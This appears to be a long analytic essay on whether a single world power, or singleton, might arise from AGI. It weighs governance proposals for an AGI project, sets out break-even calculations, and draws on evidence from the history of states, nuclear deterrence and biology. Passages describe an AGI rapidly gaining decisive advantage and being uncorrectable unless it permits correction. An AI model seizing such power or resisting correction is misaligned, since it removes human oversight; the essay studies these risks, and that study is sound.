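The most detailed recent proposals for who should control a possible singleton come from MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a research note for Forethought. They argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anybody planning it. The project would have to decide whose instructions, or what written constitution, the AGI should follow, and by default its governing board would have the final say. If the AGI then rapidly improved itself into superintelligence, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, automate nearly the whole economy, and disarm other powers without bloodshed. The project itself would then decide whether to hand power back.

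A private company is the least likely to become a singleton, because its government could monitor it and take it over. A national project would have no government above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. An international coalition would be harder to stop because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies outside it. A coalition might govern better than one country, but it would also be more likely to end up governing the world.

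MacAskill and Hadshar make their proposals tentatively, arguing only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable, not that the features are desirable overall. They concede, for example, that government projects have fewer checks than companies do, which could make an extreme concentration of power more likely.

#### A coalition of democracies

They would prefer several democratic governments to lead the project. In their simple model, each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders all had to agree to do so, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

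This assumes that the leaders' inclinations are independent. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a crisis that turned every leader towards autocracy at once, the total risk could not fall below 5 per cent however many countries joined. One reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, stressed the danger of such correlated failures. The model also assumes that a coup would need all four leaders. If one country hosted the data centres and commanded the soldiers guarding them, its leader might not need the other three. Even so, if several governments wrote the AGI's constitution together, each would have a reason to forbid the AGI from helping another country's leader stage a coup.

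The likely members are the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that the United States would accept a global democracy, and worry that a global democracy might become authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the likely member countries.

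They also argue that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while including all of humanity would multiply it by only about ten more. But the number of voters is a poor measure of moral variety. A coalition of allies might share the same blind spots, and excluding most of humanity would give powerful outsiders a reason to resist. MacAskill told Wiblin that there is a "huge tension" between wanting power to be widely distributed and designing a project like this. He sees the project mainly as a safer option than one run by the United States alone.

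#### Interim rules and fixed votes

The project's first constitution would expire after a set number of years. This provision is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the organisation.

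This is a sensible protection against mistaken values, because the members could design a better government after learning more, with AGI to advise them. But Intelsat's satellites didn't give any member the power to take over the world during the interim period. Whoever controlled a superintelligence when the rules expired might refuse to renegotiate, so an interim arrangement has to keep control divided until it expires.

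Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger shares for larger countries. If votes were proportional to population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens as fast as possible. If every country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

Fixed shares would stop countries from gaining power by increasing their populations, but they would become unfair. If two countries started with equal votes and populations, and only one grew, by 1 per cent a year, each citizen of the growing country would have less than a hundredth of the voting power of a citizen of the other after 500 years. Dukakis pointed out that groups inside each country could also keep racing to multiply in order to win its elections. Preventing this would require limits on who can create new voters, which the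 proposal doesn't include.

#### Assurances to outsiders

MacAskill and Hadshar would give countries outside the coalition a large share of the benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, because they think outsiders might otherwise steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch military strikes. They would still be reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

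An outsider would therefore have to trust a promise from a project that might soon be too strong to punish. It would help if outsiders controlled some equipment the project needed, while the project could not replace it. This is the least developed of the proposals, and the chance of avoiding a war may depend on it.

### One attempt or many

If the first AGI soon gains control of everything, its designers have to give it the right aims on the first attempt, because they can't correct it afterwards unless it lets them. In a world of many AIs with similar power, a badly designed one wouldn't necessarily be fatal, because the others could contain it and engineers could build a better successor.

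Engineers rarely get anything complicated right without testing it. Researchers in 2015 would have had little idea how to make a system like GPT-4 behave well, since they had never seen anything like it. Their successors experimented on earlier, weaker language models and so developed methods that worked fairly well.

Suppose a first attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success and a second, after people have learned from the first, has an 80 per cent chance. A singleton built on the first attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being good. If people can always survive a failure and try again, the chance of success within two attempts is 92 per cent. That chance falls to about 82 per cent if 30 per cent of failures are fatal, and to 60 per cent if all of them are.

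So the value of many attempts depends on whether one bad AI can do irreversible damage, as one person could with Bostrom's "easy nukes".

A world with several powerful agents has more chances to start well than a singleton, which has only one. But those agents then have to protect the world's values from selection, while a singleton has no rivals.

People could also spend decades learning from many limited AIs before deciding whether to create a singleton. That experience would make any attempt less risky, although methods that work on an AI people can switch off might fail on one they can't.

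### A break-even calculation

Suppose a good singleton is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0 (about as bad as extinction), and an order of several powers is worth 0.4 on average, allowing for the chance that it ends in extinction or total competition. Creating a singleton is then better only if it has more than a 40 per cent chance of being good.

A cruel permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. In general, if *V* is the value of the plural order and *B* is the value of a bad singleton, the chance of a good one has to exceed

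(*V* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

| Value of a bad singleton | Chance of a good one needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| −0.5 | 60% |
| −1 | 70% |
| −5 | 90% |

The 51 per cent chance derived earlier from the three requirements would be enough only in the first row. If the attempt itself also had a 10 per cent chance of causing a war that kills everyone, the first threshold would rise to 44 per cent and the second to 63 per cent.

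This comparison treats the choice as now or never, which favours acting now. Hanson advises people who want a world government to improve the tools of governance first, because a later and better attempt is more likely to last. Suppose a singleton created today has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and a bad one is worth 0. It passes the test, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. But if waiting 50 years would raise that chance to 70 per cent and carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Waiting is better unless the risk of extinction exceeds about 29 per cent.

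Waiting isn't possible if a ruthless rival is about to take control. The alternative to a moderately promising singleton is then the rival's singleton, and the 0.4 no longer applies. But every project in a race can make this argument about the others, whether or not it is true.

The calculation also leaves out singletons that are neither wonderful nor terrible, and it holds the value of the plural order fixed. Better treaties or defences could raise that value from 0.4 to 0.6. A singleton would then need a 60 per cent chance of being good to match it, even if a bad singleton were no worse than extinction.

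Finally, the people estimating these chances will often be the ones who hope to be in charge. Suppose ten groups could each try to create a singleton, and each singleton's true chance of being good is 30 per cent. If each group has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly believing that its own singleton is above the threshold for going ahead, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one group will try.

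## What history and biology show

No one has observed a singleton form, but states have been absorbing one another for at least 5,000 years, and living things have been merging into larger units for far longer.

### Fewer and larger states

According to the anthropologist Carneiro's *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 it had 193. Carneiro thinks war caused much of this decline, but only where the losers had nowhere to go. In the Amazon rainforest a defeated village could move away and clear new land, so villages stayed independent. On the coast of Peru, where narrow fertile valleys run through desert, defeated villages had to stay and submit, and their conquerors built chiefdoms and then kingdoms. Productive farming alone did not have this effect. The Kuikuru of Brazil farmed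 more productively than the Inca, yet lived in an independent village of about 145 people.

The whole Earth now resembles one of those valleys, since almost all habitable land belongs to somebody. Carneiro calls the trend towards a world state irresistible, but thinks it would take hundreds or even thousands of years to produce one.

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, uses an "effective number" of states that gives more weight to large ones, whereas a plain count treats Tuvalu and China alike. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of all states' shares of the world's land or population. For example, four states with shares of 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent have an effective number of 3. Over 5,000 years, the effective number has fallen from close to a million to 24 by area, and from about 1,000 to 15 by population. Taagepera's curves,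 extended into the future, reach a single state around the year 4000.

Later estimates differ. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, looked at 12,000 years of political integration and concluded that a world state would probably appear by the year 5000. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, a chapter in a 2024 book, gives a date of 3700 based on area and 5000 based on population. The chapter's two dates should match, because a state with all the land would also have all the people. The 1,300-year gap gives some idea of how imprecise the method is, and the chapter warns that projections are not predictions.

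The trend is too slow to change much over the next century. At the average rate of the past 5,000 years, the effective number of states by population would fall only from 15 to about 14. The trend has also been uneven. Taagepera finds sudden increases in the size of states around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* (Chase-Dunn and Inoue, 2010) reports 24 such jumps in five regions, amid repeated cycles of rise and decline. An invention that made distant territory easier to govern might cause another jump, but the trend can also reverse for a while. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonies became independent.

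States have not become more durable as they have grown. Large ones typically stay above half their peak size for about 130 years, and Taagepera finds no change in this figure over 5,000 years. If a world state had an even chance of surviving each 130-year period, it would have about a 1 in 200 chance of lasting 1,000 years. It might do much better without foreign enemies, but every past state has had them.

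No state has ever ruled the whole world, as Assadi points out. But for most of history nobody had the technology to govern a world state, which weakens this as evidence against a future one. The growth of states is good evidence that political units tend to merge as transport and organisation improve. It is only weak evidence that a world state will form, and hardly any evidence that one would be permanent.

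### Why China unified and Europe did not

China is the best-known case of one state repeatedly absorbing its rivals, and Europe after the fall of Rome is the best-known case of rivals surviving side by side. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, report that China was unified for 54 per cent of the years between 221 BC and 1911. They built a simulation to see whether geography could explain the difference.

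The simulation divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. In 1000 BC every hexagon is an independent state. Neighbours may fight in each five-year period, and they fight more often over productive farmland. A state's chance of winning depends on its share of the two sides' total farm output (a contest function with γ = 1). Mountains and extreme temperatures make stalemate more likely. On very rugged ground, two equal states reach a stalemate two thirds of the time. The winner takes one hexagon, and hexagons on a state's borders sometimes secede.

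By 1500, after 30 runs, China was close to complete unity on average, while Europe still had an effective number of about five states. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues then removed possible causes of the difference:

| What they removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Differences in farmland | Almost no change |
| Obstacles such as mountains, seas and climate | China unifies first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
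| Both | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

About a third of China's traditional territory lies above 1,000 metres, compared with 6 per cent of Europe. But Europe's mountains separate several regions of similar size, and its best farmland is scattered. In China, whoever controlled the fertile northern plain had enough resources to overwhelm the rugged south.

If Europe would have unified without obstacles, its division may not survive technology that lets armies cross mountains and seas easily. However, removing the obstacles in this simulation also makes secession impossible. The result therefore applies to conquerors who move freely and never lose control of what they take, but better transport guarantees only free movement.

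The simulation also leaves out alliances and improvements in weapons. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that alliances would widen the difference between Europe and China. Europe had several strong states that could combine against the strongest, as they did against Louis XIV and Napoleon. In third-century China, the kingdoms of Wu and Shu allied against Wei in the north, but they were bound to lose once Wei could draw on the whole northern plain.

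Levine and Modica count China's periods of unity more generously and get 72 per cent. They also find that a single state ruled Egypt for 87 per cent of the time between 2686 and 1069 BC, and Persia for 84 per cent of the time between 550 BC and AD 651. These figures probably overstate how common hegemony is, because each period begins with the rise of a strong state and ends with the fall of one. Including the next four centuries, when Egypt was mostly divided, would lower its figure to about 70 per cent.

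Levine and Modica treat Europe and India as exceptions, which they attribute to strong outsiders. England's population was about 8 per cent of continental Europe's, and Central Asia's was about 5 per cent of India's, but Mongolia's was less than half a per cent of China's. Population is a poor measure of an outsider's strength, though, since the Mongols had conquered all of China by 1279. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue almost the opposite, that a severe threat from one direction pushed China to centralise, while Europe faced a wider variety of smaller threats. They also argue that unity brought China lower taxes than Europe but left it more vulnerable to occasional disasters. Levine and Modica, by contrast, expect hegemonies to tax heavily.

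The effect of weapons is just as hard to generalise about. *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) credits the cannon with helping weaker and more inclusive societies survive in Europe. In Japan, however, siege cannon helped end more than a century of division.

The leading states' aims also mattered. Chase-Dunn and Inoue think Europe avoided a single empire partly because the Netherlands and Britain, which led the resistance to would-be conquerors, grew rich from trade, finance and colonies rather than by taking their neighbours' land. Their aims were limited only within Europe, since both colonised people elsewhere.

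Europe is strong evidence that several powers can coexist through more than a thousand years of technological change, but the odds of survival for any particular state were much worse. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

### Did restraint survive mass mobilisation?

In the traditional account, European wars became limited after the Thirty Years War ended in 1648. Kings fought over provinces and successions with expensive professional armies that they did not want to lose, and they usually made peace by trading territory. In 1792, revolutionary France went to war with Austria. The next year the French government declared the whole population liable for war service, and by 1794 it had about 750,000 men under arms. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought in these wars, believed that the old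 limits had disappeared because whole peoples now took part in war.

The Napoleonic Wars are a useful test because weapons barely changed. Armies still fought with muskets and horse-drawn cannon, but France had found a better way to mobilise its people. In Hausken's model, groups survive partly because their members leave the fighting to others, which suggests that better mobilisation should favour hegemony. Napoleon did come close to dominating the continent before his enemies adopted some of the same methods and defeated him together.

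Historians generally agree that armies grew and that governments demanded more from their citizens, but they disagree about how sharp the break was. David Bell argues in *The First Total War* (2007) that it was sharp and that new ideas about war were its main cause. Jeremy Black argues that earlier wars were less limited than in the traditional account. Ute Planert, who studied southern Germany, finds that civilians' experience of war after 1792 had much in common with that of earlier generations.

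The evidence supports some of this scepticism. Louis XIV already had about 340,000 soldiers in the 1690s, roughly 1.7 per cent of the French population, compared with 2.7 per cent in 1794. Prussia may have lost a tenth of its people in the Seven Years War of 1756 to 1763, when its enemies wanted to reduce it to a minor power. Restraint also didn't protect Poland, which Austria, Prussia and Russia divided among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

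The period after 1815 is more encouraging. Prussia kept conscription, and any great power could have raised a mass army, but the Concert of Europe still kept most wars limited. In 1870 Prussia and its German allies mobilised about a million men against France. They won and took Alsace and part of Lorraine, but left France a great power. Restraint had broken down when mass armies first appeared, and it returned while states could still raise them, though only after more than twenty years of war and several million deaths.

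The later successes in limiting war may also have misled people. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Austria and Russia had understood that they were starting a total war rather than another limited war like that of 1870.

This history is moderate evidence that great powers can restore limits after a new method of fighting has broken them. They could do so because they survived the breakdown, and they might not survive one caused by a much more destructive method. Many smaller states did not survive even this breakdown. Germany had about 300 territories before the French wars and about 40 states afterwards.

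### What survivors can learn from the nuclear era

At least two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and none has used them against another. The table shows how likely 77 years without nuclear war would be at different levels of risk.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record of avoiding nuclear war so far is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but it is only about twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as under one of 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding nuclear war over the next 500 years would be 61 per cent if the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, and less than 1 per cent if it were 1 per cent.

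The absence of a past nuclear war is also harder to interpret if such a war would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to observe it. Suppose that 1,000 planets invent nuclear weapons and each then has a 3 per cent yearly risk of extinction. After 77 years, about 96 of them will still have inhabitants, all of whom will see a perfect safety record even though their yearly risk is still 3 per cent.

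Survival can still be evidence of safety. Suppose instead that 1,000 planets have a yearly risk of 3 per cent and another 1,000 have a risk of 0.1 per cent. About 96 of the first group and 926 of the second will survive, so someone who knows only that their planet has survived should be about 91 per cent confident that it is one of the safer ones.

A planet's record of survival is harder to interpret if all planets are alike and nobody knows whether they are all safe or all dangerous. Some planets would survive in either case, and their inhabitants would see the same record. Some philosophers think this record favours neither possibility. Others think survivors should favour safety, because there would be more survivors if the planets were safe.

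The philosopher John Leslie offered a comparison that supports the second view. If all fifty marksmen in a firing squad miss, the survivor should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. The other side can reply that with enough firing squads, somebody would survive by luck and feel the same surprise.

This disagreement matters less for nuclear wars that leave survivors, because the survivors could record what happened. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the term "anthropic shadow" for the way extinction hides the worst disasters from anyone studying the past. Near misses are more useful because they remain visible. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported approaching American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Ten crises, each with a 10 per cent chance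 of leading to war, would have left the world only a 35 per cent chance of avoiding war in all of them, but nobody knows the true chance in any of the real crises.

The nuclear era is weak evidence for lasting coexistence. Rivals with immensely destructive weapons have left each other alive for decades, which some people in 1949 doubted they could do, but this doesn't show that they can do so for centuries.

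### When competitors merge

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of *major transitions* in evolution. In many of them, things that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduced as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, and cells into bodies. Mitochondria, which supply energy in plant and animal cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. In *What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There*, Fabiano and Caleiro see human history as a continuation of this growth in cooperation, from bands of hunter-gatherers to the European Union.

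Merging works when the parts can no longer gain much at each other's expense. Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg, so all their cells have nearly the same genes. A liver cell will have no descendants in the next generation, but copies of its genes can be passed on through the animal's eggs or sperm. Mitochondria usually come only from the mother, which keeps unrelated mitochondria from competing inside one cell.

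The parts lost most of their independence in these mergers. Human mitochondria cannot live outside a cell, and they have only 37 genes left, while their bacterial ancestor probably had thousands. If states or people merged as completely, hardly anyone would call the result benevolent. Single-celled organisms are still everywhere, so merging was not the only way to survive.

#### Cancer

Competition can also return inside a merged unit. A cancer starts when mutations let a cell ignore the signals that limit its growth. Its descendants multiply faster than their neighbours and acquire further mutations, and the most successful lines spread, even though they usually die with the body. Cells defend against this by repairing their DNA or killing themselves when the damage is too great, and the immune system destroys many abnormal cells. Even so, about four in ten Americans are diagnosed with cancer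 at some point in their lives.

Larger bodies are not necessarily worse at controlling cancer. Elephants have many times more cells than people but do not seem to get more cancer. One reason may be that they have about 20 copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have one. This gives some reason to hope that a very large political unit could keep its own factions in check.

But elephants acquired their defences against cancer through competition with other animals. Those with poor defences died younger and left fewer offspring. There would be no population of singletons from which selection could remove the failures, so a singleton would have to get its defences right by design. Those defences would also need to last, whereas an elephant's only have to work long enough for it to reproduce. Some cancers outlive their hosts. Tasmanian devils spread a facial tumour by biting each other,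 and its cells are still multiplying long after the death of the animal in which they first appeared.

Fabiano and Caleiro expect something similar in societies. Even if a world community banned favouritism towards existing groups, new factions would form, because people who had worked well together would prefer to do so again and good organisers would attract followers. Preventing this completely would mean abolishing long-term friendships, families and leaders, and with them most of what the community was supposed to protect.

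They also argue that groups which favour their own members defeat more tolerant ones. A reader replied that tolerant groups would ally with each other more easily, and so could outnumber the rest.

Evolution provides strong evidence that competitors can merge and stay merged, as mitochondria and their host cells have for more than a billion years. But no organism has ever included all of life, so every merged organism has still had outside competitors. The analogy therefore supports larger alliances better than it supports a singleton.

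### Measurements that would help

#### Decisiveness

Records of battles could provide estimates of γ. If sides with twice their enemy's strength win 59 per cent of the time, γ is about 0.5; if they win 67 per cent, it is 1, and if they win 80 per cent, it is 2. The economist Sung-Ha Hwang has fitted contest functions to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, partly to find out whether the ratio of forces or the difference between them predicts results better.

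Such estimates may understate the importance of numbers, because weaker commanders often avoid battle unless they have some other advantage, such as surprise. The stronger side can also be more likely to win a war than to win any one battle in it. Suppose γ is 1 for each battle and one side is twice as strong as the other. The stronger side then has a two-thirds chance of winning each battle. If the first side to win three battles wins the war, the stronger side has a 79 per cent chance of winning the war, so γ for the whole war is about 1.9.

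Researchers have better estimates of the advantage that terrain gives defenders. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite the military historian Trevor Dupuy, whose formula makes a defender on difficult ground about twice as effective as an attacker of equal strength. Studies of Iwo Jima and the American Civil War found a similar effect. These figures may not apply to drones or cyberattacks, for which researchers would need data from exercises and recent wars. A γ that stayed well below 1 would favour continued coexistence, and one that rose far above 1 would favour hegemony.

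#### The cost of verification

Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Inspection was manageable because missiles are large and few factories make them. Trials could show whether inspectors can check a limit on AI training as reliably, how many secrets they learn while doing so, and how long a team paid to cheat can avoid detection. If inspectors consistently catch cheats within weeks and a breach takes years to exploit, agreements between separate powers become much more promising.

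#### How long leads last

Light cavalry transformed the size of states in the Middle East around 600 BC and, according to Taagepera, reached China about 400 years later. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. Leads have clearly become shorter in years, but growth has also sped up, so it is better to measure leads in doublings.

Assadi notes that industrialisation took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. Britain gained a vast empire but never ruled the other great powers, and within about a century the United States and Germany had overtaken its industry. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about three times in a century. A rival whose capability doubled every month would gain as much from a three-month lead. Historical leads of three doublings did not produce a singleton, so repeated leads of ten or more doublings would be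 a much more serious warning.

#### What competitors can afford besides competing

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the world spent about 2.5 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2024. In the simplest model of fighting and production, where rivals spend γ/(1 + γ) of their resources on arms, this would imply a γ of about 0.026. More likely, γ is higher, and trade, nuclear deterrence and habits of restraint keep spending far below what the model predicts. At the height of the Second World War, Germany and the Soviet Union each spent more than half their national income on the war. A lasting rise towards that level in peacetime would be clear evidence of total competition.

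Total competition through markets would not show up in military budgets. To detect it, economists could compare how fast countries and companies grow with how much they spend on things that do not help them compete, such as leisure, art and care for people who will never work again. They would need decades of data, because errors in economic statistics can easily hide a small yearly disadvantage.
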